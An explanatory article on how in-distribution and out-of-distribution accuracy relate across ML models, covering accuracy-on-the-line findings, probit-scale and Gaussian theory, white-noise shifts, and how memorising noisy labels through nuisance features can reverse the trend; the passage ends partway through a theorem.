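# Accuracy on the wrong line: how noise and nuisance features break the link between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

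## In-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and the line that usually joins them

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of answers a model gets right on new test data from the same source as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on test data from a different source. Across many models, the two rise together along a nearly straight line, a finding researchers call accuracy-on-the-line. This matters because developers can usually measure only ID accuracy before release, but the model is then used on data from other sources.

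The finding has exceptions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can turn negative, with higher ID accuracy going with lower OOD accuracy (accuracy-on-the-wrong-line), when models memorise wrong training labels with the help of features irrelevant to the task. They added that more training data does not fix this and may make it worse.

### From one spam filter to a scatter plot

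*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) introduces the problem with a spam filter. A company trains the filter on its current users' email and then wants to give it to a new user, whose mail is different. Suppose the filter correctly sorts 950 of 1,000 current users' messages that were held back from training, and 880 of 1,000 messages from the new user's inbox. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy is 95%, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is 88%.

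One filter gives only one pair of accuracies, which isn't enough to show how the two are related. So the company builds many filters from the same users' mail, with different algorithms and settings. It tests each one on both sets of messages and plots it as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. If the points lie close to a rising line, the best filter for the current users is also about the best for the new one, even though every filter does worse on the new user's mail. The line depends on the family of models and the pair of data sources, so another new user would give another line, or perhaps none.

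Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found the first clear lines of this kind while testing a suspicion that ten years of tuning against the same test images had inflated reported accuracies. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of web photographs), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, one strong network fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, and an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

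Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy, minus 72.7 points. Each point gained on the old images went with about 1.7 points on the new ones. Later models' gains should have been smaller on the new images, not larger, if years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old test images.

### Miller and colleagues' 3,000 models

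The rebuilt test sets were near-copies of the originals, so the lines might have appeared only for such similar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, which gave the phenomenon its name, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the lines held. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. The older methods fell on the same lines as the neural networks.

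They used R² to measure how tight a line was. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight-line fit on ID accuracy accounts for, and it runs from 0 to 1.

| Training data | OOD test data | What differs | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New images, same recipe | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
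| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C Fog | Artificial fog over the test images | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New images, same recipe | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS OOD | Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects OOD | Rendered objects in altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

The satellite result is perhaps the most informative of these, because nobody constructed the shift for a test. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and each model's OOD score is its accuracy in the world region where it performs worst. The line still accounts for 98% of the variation.

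A high R² means that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well, but it doesn't show whether OOD accuracy rises or falls as ID accuracy increases. The slope gives that direction, since a steeply falling line can have an R² of 0.99 just as a rising one can.

Miller and colleagues then varied the training one element at a time, using CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-10.2 as the OOD test. They changed model size, the optimisation method and the strength of regularisation (the penalties that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). They tested networks after every pass through the training data. They also trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training images. R² stayed at 0.99 in each experiment. Models trained on less data or for less time were lower on the same line.

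Training on data from a third source could change the line. On iWildCam-WILDS, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed one line (R² of 0.881), and networks trained only on the camera photographs followed another, much looser one (R² of 0.536). On the satellite images, training on ImageNet first only moved models further up the existing line. Miller and colleagues also reported distribution shifts with a weak line or none, including tissue slides from a hospital not seen in training and Gaussian noise added to test images.

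### Why the older theory did not predict it

Theory about learning from one source and predicting on another existed long before 2021. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a classifier's error on the new source is at most the sum of three terms: its error on the old source, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the difference between the two sources' labelling rules. Miller and colleagues summarised results of this type as an inequality:

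|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d

where d is a distance between the two distributions.

If d is 0.2 for the spam filters, a filter with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%, and one with 95% may have any from 75% to 100%. The weaker filter could therefore beat the stronger by 25 points on the new user's mail, and the inequality allows a falling line as well as a rising one. It narrows OOD accuracy to a small range only when d is close to zero, in which case the two accuracies are nearly equal. Yet on the measured lines, OOD accuracy was well below ID accuracy and still almost perfectly predictable from it.

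Part of the answer is that such bounds have to cover every possible classifier, while the classifiers people train resemble each other. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, quantified this resemblance by measuring how often the less accurate model in a pair gets an example right that the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, the probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs. So each model gets right almost everything that less accurate models get right, and more.

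In a nested family, the gap in accuracy between two neighbours is the share of examples that only the better one solves. If the new test set scales all those shares by similar factors, the models' ID and OOD accuracies fall close to a line. Mania and Sra proved that this happens when the models are nearly nested and the shift is modest. They also showed that nesting alone is not enough. Three perfectly nested models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90% if the shift is arbitrary. The line therefore depends on the models and shifts that researchers have studied, and no law of learning prevents OOD accuracy from falling as ID accuracy rises.

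### The probit scale

A straight line through raw accuracies cannot hold everywhere, since accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. The CIFAR-10 formula above gives a model with 43% ID accuracy an OOD accuracy of about zero, although random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. This scale has no upper limit, and the lines are substantially straighter on it. The R² values in the table refer to this scale.

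On a hypothetical line with slope 0.8 that passes through the origin, a model with 90% ID accuracy would have 84.7% OOD accuracy. The probit value of 90% is 1.282, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 1.025, which converts back to 84.7%.

| ID accuracy | Probit value | Times 0.8 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.524 | 0.420 | 66.3% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 1.025 | 84.7% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.316 | 90.6% |
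| 99% | 2.326 | 1.861 | 96.9% |

When ID accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, OOD accuracy rises by 16.3 points, compared with 5.9 points when ID accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. These pairs of accuracies trace a curve on ordinary axes but a straight line on probit axes.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why this scale might be the natural one. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on that set works out as

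Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

and its probit value is the expression inside the outer brackets. That expression is linear in s. Two test sets give two linear functions of the same skill, so each is a linear function of the other, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1). The invented slope of 0.8 would arise if both sets were equally hard on average but difficulty were more spread out in the second, say with a standard deviation of 1.46 against 1. Recht and colleagues warned against taking this for the true explanation. It does contain the assumption that matters, though, which is that one number per classifier, its skill, governs performance on both sets. A classifier that does well on one set by means that hurt it on the other has no place in the model.

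### What people use the line for

The line is mainly useful for choosing a model. Labelled data from where a model will be used is expensive and often does not exist yet. The spam company, for example, cannot test on mail from customers it has not signed. Miller and colleagues pointed out that if the line holds for the shifts ahead, one can pick the best model for those shifts by picking the best one on the ID test set. But a company with no OOD labels cannot directly check whether the line holds.

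Once the line has been fitted, it can also be used to estimate a model's OOD performance from its ID performance, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes. But Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) noted that the correlation alone does not give the actual OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data.

Researchers who study robustness use the line as a baseline. A training method can raise OOD accuracy just by producing a better model overall, which moves the model up the line. To show robustness beyond that, the method has to put the model above the line. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that disturbs images in gradual steps, larger models did better on the disturbed images. But after controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models was −0.358, so the extra parameters themselves had not helped. Some readers also infer from the line that features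 which help ID accuracy and harm OOD accuracy must be rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*.

Most of the founding evidence concerns image classifiers from before 2021, but a similar pattern has since appeared in language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared losses instead of accuracies. A loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), loss on one body of text predicted loss on another, and on question-answering tests, along a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way, while replacing the transformer architecture with Mamba, a quite different one, barely moved it. *Do Generalisation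 Results Generalise?* (2025) treats a link between in-domain and out-of-domain performance in language models as expected, and subtracts it before looking for anything else.

Rankings of finished language models are less stable than rankings of image models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt observes that the order of image models carried over from ImageNet to many other datasets, while their accuracies did not. The order even survived when researchers retrained the main architectures on a deliberately messy collection of web images. This is some evidence that messy data need not upset a ranking, though the experiment did not measure OOD accuracy because the models were retrained on the new data. With language models, nobody outside the developer controls what each model was trained on, and a model may do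 well on a test because its training data resembled the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings, even when they are meant to test similar skills. Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them.

### Signal, nuisance and spurious features

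Whether a line can reverse depends on which features the models use. A signal feature is a property of the input that determines the label in every distribution being considered. For the spam filter, a link to a forged bank login page would come close to being one. A nuisance feature, such as the exact second a message arrived, carries no information about the label.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but elsewhere it does not, or it predicts the opposite label. Suppose a spam filter's current users all work in one English-speaking office, where a message in Portuguese is nearly always spam. A filter that learns to block Portuguese will be accurate on their mail, but for a new user in Lisbon it will block messages from her family. Image backgrounds are the standard example in research, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan,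 Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies why models rely on such features even when the task is easy to learn without them. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the data one has in mind. Blocking Portuguese would be a good rule if the filter were used only in that office. The survey *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers typically apply the term to correlations that do not hold at test time.

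Training rewards a model for using a spurious feature because the feature raises ID accuracy. A nuisance feature does not raise ID accuracy, and it helps a model fit the training set only when some of the labels are wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training messages have the wrong label. A filter that relies on signal features alone will match at most 950 of the labels. To match the rest, it needs features that identify those 50 messages, and nuisance features can do this. For example, one message may be the only one that arrived at 14:07:32 and is 1,913 characters long. A filter that matches all 1,000 labels in this way interpolates its training data, which means it fits the training set with zero error, wrong labels included. (Miller and colleagues use "interpolation" in an unrelated sense, for mixing a model's answers with random guesses.) Large modern networks often interpolate, and wrong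 labels are common in datasets assembled automatically from the web.

### Three places where noise can enter

"Noisy data" can mean several things, and the conclusions depend on which one is meant. Label noise is error in the training labels, as when a current user clicks "spam" on a newsletter she had ordered. Input noise is corruption of the inputs when the labels are correct. It can occur in training, as when a storage fault garbles the text of old messages, or in testing, as when the new user's mail arrives garbled at a filter that learned from clean text.

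Noise in the test inputs doesn't change the trained models. If only the OOD test set is noisy, the points on the scatter plot can move up or down but not sideways, and any change in the line reflects how accurately models trained on clean data classify noisy inputs. Noise in the training data changes the models, so both accuracies can change. A garbled training message with the right label gives a model poor evidence for a correct answer. When a clear message has the wrong label, a model can match that label only by memorising it or by learning a wrong rule.

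## Gaussian noise in test images: why the line exists and one way it breaks

The simplest case to analyse is noise in the test images alone. Miller and colleagues studied it by training all their models on clean images and testing them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images.

### Fog, brightness and two kinds of noise

How well the line fit depended heavily on the corruption. R² was 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for a change of brightness, and snow, frost, blur and a few others also gave clean lines. Isotropic Gaussian noise, also known as white noise, adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, with the same spread everywhere. Its R² was only 0.44. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that on difficult shifts such as this one, networks with ID accuracies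 of 92% to 95% could have OOD accuracies from 10% to 50%.

Miller and colleagues suspected that the link was weak because the noise had a different covariance from the images. A covariance matrix records how much each pixel varies and how much each pair of pixels varies together. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variation between images is in broad patches of light and colour, and little is in fine detail. White noise disturbs both equally. When they instead used noise of similar magnitude with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

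That comparison rules out the amount of noise as the explanation. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) repeated it using the rate at which two models give the same answer, and again found a stronger trend with the matched noise. But the matched noise still gave a looser trend than fog did, and Miller and colleagues had no theory of why fog preserves the linear trend. They also left unexplained why many of the same corruptions gave straighter trends on ImageNet-C, the equivalent benchmark for ImageNet.

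### A Gaussian model of the line

The idea of matching the covariance came from a small mathematical model. The model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs from the two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction.

A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If θ is the list of weights and ‖θ‖ its length, the sum has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier is right whenever the sum has the same sign as y, so

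ID accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

and the expression in the outer brackets is its probit value. It measures how far apart the classes are along the classifier's direction, relative to their spread.

Next comes the shift. The new data have class centres ±μ′ and standard deviation σ′, where

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

An α below 1 brings the two classes closer together, and a γ above 1 widens the clouds. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the centres move along it. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

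OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

If β is zero, the last term vanishes and every linear classifier, good or bad, lies exactly on a line of slope α/γ. Otherwise the last term scatters the points around that line. Miller and colleagues' theorem limits the scatter: with probability at least 1 − δ,

|OOD probit − (α/γ) × ID probit| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Moving the class centres along Δ therefore barely affects the classifier.

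The simulation used d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.136. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy should then have 81.5% OOD accuracy if it lies on the line, and between about 78% and 85% if it lies within the bound. With d = 1,000 and the other values unchanged, the bound would be ten times as wide, allowing OOD accuracy anywhere from 32% to 99%. The simulated linear classifiers followed the predicted line closely, as did nearest neighbours and random forests, nonlinear methods that the theorem does not cover.

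### How white noise changes the order

The round clouds matter here. Real features differ in spread, and Miller and colleagues allowed for this by replacing σ² with a covariance matrix Σ. The probit value of a classifier is then

θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

on the original data. White noise of variance s² changes it to

θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²).

The new term depends on the length of θ, which ID accuracy does not determine, so two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can have different OOD accuracies. The ratio between a classifier's ID and OOD probit values is the same for every classifier only if Σ has equal variance in all directions.

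An example with two invented features shows the effect. Feature 1 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Feature 2 averages +3 and −3, with a standard deviation of 2, and varies independently of feature 1. A classifier that uses only feature 1 has a probit value of 1/0.5 = 2, or 97.7% accuracy, and one that uses only feature 2 has 3/2 = 1.5, or 93.3%.

Adding white noise of variance 4 to both features raises the variance of feature 1 from 0.25 to 4.25, so its probit value falls to 1/√4.25 = 0.485. The variance of feature 2 rises from 4 to 8, so its probit value falls only to 3/√8 = 1.061. The table also includes two classifiers that combine the features, and a different shift that doubles both variances.

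| Classifier | Original data | White noise of variance 4 | Both variances doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights for the original data | 99.4% | 76.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature 1 only | 97.7% | 68.6% | 92.1% |
| Equal weights | 97.4% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Feature 2 only | 93.3% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Doubling both variances divides every probit value by √2, so the classifiers keep their order and stay on a line. White noise changes their order because it multiplies the variance of feature 1 by 17 but only doubles that of feature 2. Feature 1 was useful in the original data because it varied little within each class, even though its class averages were close together. The best classifier for the original data gives feature 1 more than five times the weight of feature 2, and it drops to third place on the noisy data. Weighting the features equally lowers ID accuracy by two points but raises accuracy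 on the noisy data by ten.

Miller and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with 500 features, ten of which had a hundredth of the variance of the others. Ridge regularisation, which penalises the length of θ, made classifiers more accurate on noisy data, but penalising the sum of the absolute weights did not. Similarly, a network that relies on faint detail in photographs could do very well on clean images but lose more accuracy than other networks when white noise covers that detail.

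This mechanism differs from the one Sanyal and colleagues proposed. Here the training labels are all correct, no classifier has memorised anything, and both features carry real information about the label before and after the shift. White noise can reverse the order of a particular pair of classifiers, as it does with the two single-feature ones, but Miller and colleagues saw a weaker correlation across their CIFAR-10 models, not the reversed one that label noise can produce.

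### The same conditions inside neural networks

Images aren't Gaussian, and the networks that classify them aren't linear, but the last layer of such a network is usually a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Kim and colleagues checked whether the model's conditions hold for those features. They recorded the features' class means and covariances for clean CIFAR-10 images and for images with white noise, then measured how well the two sets matched. A value of 1 on their measure means that the shift has changed only the scale, in which case the line is exact.

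They then tried test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled test data. The version in the table recomputes the averages and spreads that the network's batch-normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs.

| Networks | Match of class means | Match of covariances | R² of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, not adapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| No normalisation layers | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
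| Layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The line was straighter when the match was better. Kim and colleagues also give 0.39 for the first R², but the increase is large with either figure. Based on the change in scale of the features, the model predicted a slope (α/γ) of 0.751 for the adapted networks, and the measured slope was 0.758.

On ImageNet-C with shot noise, another pixel-level corruption, the adapted networks showed a strong line even though their OOD accuracies were still about 40 points below their ID accuracies. The line there was therefore not just a result of adaptation making the two accuracies nearly equal. The evidence covers only four kinds of network, and Kim and colleagues do not offer a full theoretical explanation. Still, this is better evidence for the covariance account than the matched-noise experiment alone,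 because it tests the conditions where the networks make a linear decision.

### When the shift and the models are not independent

The theorem also assumes that Δ is independent of the classifiers. Someone who knows θ can point Δ directly against it, and high dimension then gives no protection. Miller and colleagues did this to one classifier in their simulation, with a Δ only 3% as long as the random one. By the formula above, that lowers the classifier's OOD probit by 0.47. If its ID accuracy were 90%, its OOD accuracy would fall from 81.5% to about 66%. Classifiers with other weights would lose less, so the points would no longer form a line.

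In practice, this happens with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to fool a model. By 2021, CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist them could reach about 65% accuracy under a standard attack and 91% on clean images. Ordinary networks scored between 0% and 10% under the same attack, so no single line could fit both groups. A milder case is a test set built from one model's mistakes. ImageNet-A contains only web images that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, and researchers who fit a trend to it use two pieces that meet at that network's accuracy.

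Pretraining on other data can break the independence in a way that helps the models, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution, one closer to the OOD data. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell, and the models roughly followed a separate line for each amount of extra data. Among real models, ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 also formed a separate line, with OOD accuracy closer to ID accuracy. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, was above the usual line on several variants of ImageNet but not clearly above it on satellite photographs. Miller and colleagues suggested that its web images included far fewer examples relevant to the satellite task.

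### Later theory on when the line holds

Most of the more recent work is about how far the conditions can be relaxed. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024) considered linear models with ridge regularisation when the number of dimensions and the number of training examples grow together. For squared error, they proved that ID and OOD error lie on an exact line. For classification error, they proved only that OOD error rises whenever ID error does, along a curve that need not be straight. This is enough to rank models within a family, but not across families, because different families follow different curves. The proof also assumes that the training inputs have equal variance in every direction in which they vary at all, which excludes the two-feature example above. They note that this assumption is stronger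 than necessary.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, used the same Gaussian setting to study agreement between models. They proved that when accuracies stray from the line, agreement rates must stray from it too, and that they stray further as the accuracies do. Because agreement requires no labels, a developer with unlabelled OOD data could check it for a warning that the line has failed. The proof covers classifiers that mix the best possible classifier with a random one. Tests with deep networks on CIFAR-10-C supported the result.

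In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed the line. They concluded that these datasets are poor tests of such reliance, so a strong line on them is weak evidence that models have avoided spurious features. Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a concrete form of the condition, in which the non-causal correlation outside the training distribution either reverses or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. In the example above, white noise weakens feature 1 in this second way, lowering the ratio of its squared mean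 to its variance from 4 to 0.24, even though feature 1 is not spurious.

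## A linear classifier that memorises wrong labels: the simulation and the theorem

Wrong training labels change the models themselves, unlike white noise in the test images. The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data in which they knew exactly which feature carried the signal, and proved a theorem about the kind of classifier the simulation produced.

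### One signal feature and 299 nuisance features

Each simulated example has 300 features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only feature 1 depends on the label. In 90% of examples, it is drawn from a normal distribution centred on y with variance 0.15. In the other 10%, the centre is 1 − y, so feature 1 is sometimes misleading even when the label is correct. The other 299 are nuisance features, with mean zero and variance 0.1 in both classes. Sanyal and colleagues then flipped 20% of the training labels at random.

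With this recipe as described, no linear classifier can exceed about 92.6% accuracy. But the plots for training without label noise show about 93% to 96%, so some detail of the code probably differed from the description.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which predicts +1 when its score (the weighted sum of the features) is positive. The weights are chosen to make the training labels probable while keeping the sum of the absolute weights small (an ℓ1 penalty). This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so one can count the features the classifier uses. Nuisance density is the number of nuisance features with a non-zero weight, and nuisance sensitivity is how large those weights are.

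The ID test uses fresh examples with correct labels, so a classifier gets no credit for reproducing wrong ones. The OOD test starts from the same kind of example and adds a random shift to the nuisance features. For nuisance feature i, the shift has variance 0.001 and mean

νᵢ = −0.25 × sign(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight that the trained classifier gives the feature. A feature with a positive weight moves down and one with a negative weight moves up, and both changes lower the score. Feature 1 doesn't move, so a classifier that used only feature 1 would have the same accuracy on both tests.

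### More data, with and without wrong labels

When all the training labels were correct, larger training sets raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the classifiers lay on a rising line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. With 20% of the labels wrong, larger training sets still raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. In the plot that Sanyal and colleagues use to introduce the effect, OOD accuracy falls from about 51.6% to 49.8% as ID accuracy rises from about 60% to 70%.

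That is a fall of less than two points, from an accuracy already close to 50%. The shift lowers the score of every example in both classes. Positive examples cross zero and become errors, while negative examples get more negative scores. Since the classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every example a negative score is right half the time. At 20% label noise, the shift had already brought accuracy close to this 50% floor with the smallest training sets, so larger ones could lower it only slightly.

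Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment at five noise rates. The table gives approximate ranges, taken from their plots, across training sets of different sizes.

| Training labels flipped | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92–96% | 80–88% |
| 5% | 85–90% | 60–70% |
| 10% | 72–84% | 51–57% |
| 15% | 64–80% | 50–54% |
| 20% | 56–72% | 50–53% |

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy went from positive to nearly inverse as the noise rate increased. But OOD accuracy fell most with the first 5% of wrong labels, which lowered it by about 20 points and ID accuracy by 6 or 7. So label noise can cause most of the loss in OOD accuracy at rates too low to fully reverse the relation.

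### Where the weight goes

As with the mislabelled messages in the spam example, the classifier can match a flipped label only through nuisance features, because more weight on feature 1 makes the fit to that label worse. At a noise rate of 20%, the classifier has 32 wrong labels to match in a training set of 160 examples and 60 in a set of 300.

The simulated classifiers behaved accordingly, with a nuisance density of roughly 15 to 45 features. Both density and sensitivity grew faster with training set size when more labels were wrong. The additional correct labels also improved the estimate of the weight on feature 1, so ID accuracy could keep rising.

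Extra nuisance weights do much more harm out of distribution than in distribution because the shift moves every nuisance feature in the harmful direction at once. Suppose a classifier uses m nuisance features, each with a weight of size b. On in-distribution data, some of them raise an example's score and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of b√(0.1m), which grows with the square root of m. The shift lowers the score by 0.25bm, which grows in proportion to m. With 9 nuisance features the shift is 2.4 times the standard deviation, and with 36 it is 4.7 times.

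An invented example shows how this can reverse the order of two classifiers. Classifier A gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and uses 9 nuisance features with weights of size 0.5. Classifier B, which represents a classifier trained on more data, gives feature 1 a weight of 2 and uses 36 nuisance features with weights of size 0.4. The variances are the same as in the simulation, but feature 1 is always centred on y to simplify the arithmetic.

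| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, shift opposed to every weight | OOD accuracy, shift of the same size with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.9% | 71.0% | 91.6% |
| B | 96.7% | 53.5% | 94.6% |

B is almost two points better on ID data but 17 points worse under the simulation's shift. The last column uses a shift that moves each nuisance feature just as far, but up or down at random with equal probability, and assumes that the net effect on the score has its typical size. Most of the movements then cancel, and B is better on both tests.

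### A different shift for every classifier

The random signs matter because the simulation has no single OOD test set. Each classifier gets its own shift, computed from its weights after training. Miller and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the shift is independent of the classifiers. They too broke the linear trend by directing a shift against one classifier.

To test how much the direction of the shift matters, Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the mean shift and the opposite of the classifier's weights, so that 0° is the most harmful direction and 90° is neutral. Without label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together at every angle tested. With label noise, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when the angle was below about 45°, and the relation became more positive as the angle approached 90°.

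*Accuracy on the wrong line* takes this as support for the generality of its result, since the shift need not directly oppose the weights. It also argues that an exactly perpendicular shift is very unlikely and that even slight opposition is enough. But in high dimensions, a random shift should be nearly perpendicular, as in Miller and colleagues' theorem. With 299 dimensions, a random direction typically lies within about 3° of perpendicular, and 45° is about twelve standard deviations away. A shift unrelated to the classifier would therefore almost always fall in the part of the experiment where the relation was positive.

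So the simulation supports accuracy-on-the-wrong-line only when something makes the shift oppose the weights. An adversary would do this. A spurious feature might also do it, because training gives the feature a weight in one direction and the new data then move the feature in the other. Sanyal and colleagues built their experiments on coloured digits and satellite images this way. Models trained on the same wrong labels will also tend to share some nuisance weights, so a shift that opposes one model's weights may well oppose the others'. But this doesn't explain why a natural shift would oppose any of them.

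### Regularisation and the limits of the data experiment

Sanyal and colleagues also varied the strength of the ℓ1 penalty. Increasing it reduced nuisance density and sensitivity, eventually to zero, though this took a stronger penalty with wrong labels than with correct ones. ID and OOD accuracy both increased with the penalty. Under label noise, classifiers trained on larger datasets still had lower OOD accuracy at every penalty strength.

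The falling line, where OOD accuracy drops as ID accuracy rises, appears among classifiers that differ in the amount of training data. Among those that differ only in regularisation, ID and OOD accuracy rise together even with label noise, so a developer who chose the penalty by ID accuracy would also improve OOD accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' image experiments, both kinds of change moved models along the same rising line.

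Sanyal and colleagues attribute the effect to interpolation, but the penalty on the weights works against an exact fit. They do not report the simulated classifiers' training error, and the classifiers may have memorised only some of the wrong labels. If so, the simulation is evidence that partial memorisation is enough to produce the effect.

The training set size matters too. The experiments with label noise used up to about 360 examples with 300 features, so a linear classifier could fit a large share of the labels, right or wrong. With a million examples it could not, and the best weight for every nuisance feature would be close to zero, because the flipped labels have no consistent relation to any of them. OOD accuracy should therefore recover as the training set grows further. The claim that more data lowers OOD accuracy applies while the model can still memorise the wrong labels. Large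 neural networks often can, since developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset.

The effect also requires memorisation to harm ID accuracy fairly little, since otherwise ID accuracy would not rise. Researchers call overfitting benign when a model interpolates noisy labels and still does well on new data from the same source. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews this work and proves a contrary result for one class of smooth functions, where interpolators with close to the smallest possible norm keep some excess ID error however much data they get. The harm to ID accuracy thus depends on the kind of model, and one cannot assume that the simulation's trade-off holds for other models.

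### Theorem 1

The theorem concerns a trained classifier with weights w and nuisance density m. A shift δ adds an independent random amount to each nuisance feature and leaves the signal features unchanged. The shift has mean ν, and σ limits the spread of each component (for a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation). The theorem requires three properties.

The nuisance weights that the classifier uses must be neither too small nor too large:

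τ ≤ |wᵢ| ≤ M.

The mean shift must oppose the weights by at least γ, which is an average over the nuisance features in use, with larger weights counting for more:

−Σ wᵢνᵢ ≥ γ Σ |wᵢ|, with γ > 0.

And the classifier must not be too confident. An example's margin is the distance of its score from zero, and every example x with a positive score must satisfy

w·x ≤ τγm.

If C is the largest of these positive scores, then for every such example the probability that the shift turns the score negative or zero is at least

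1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

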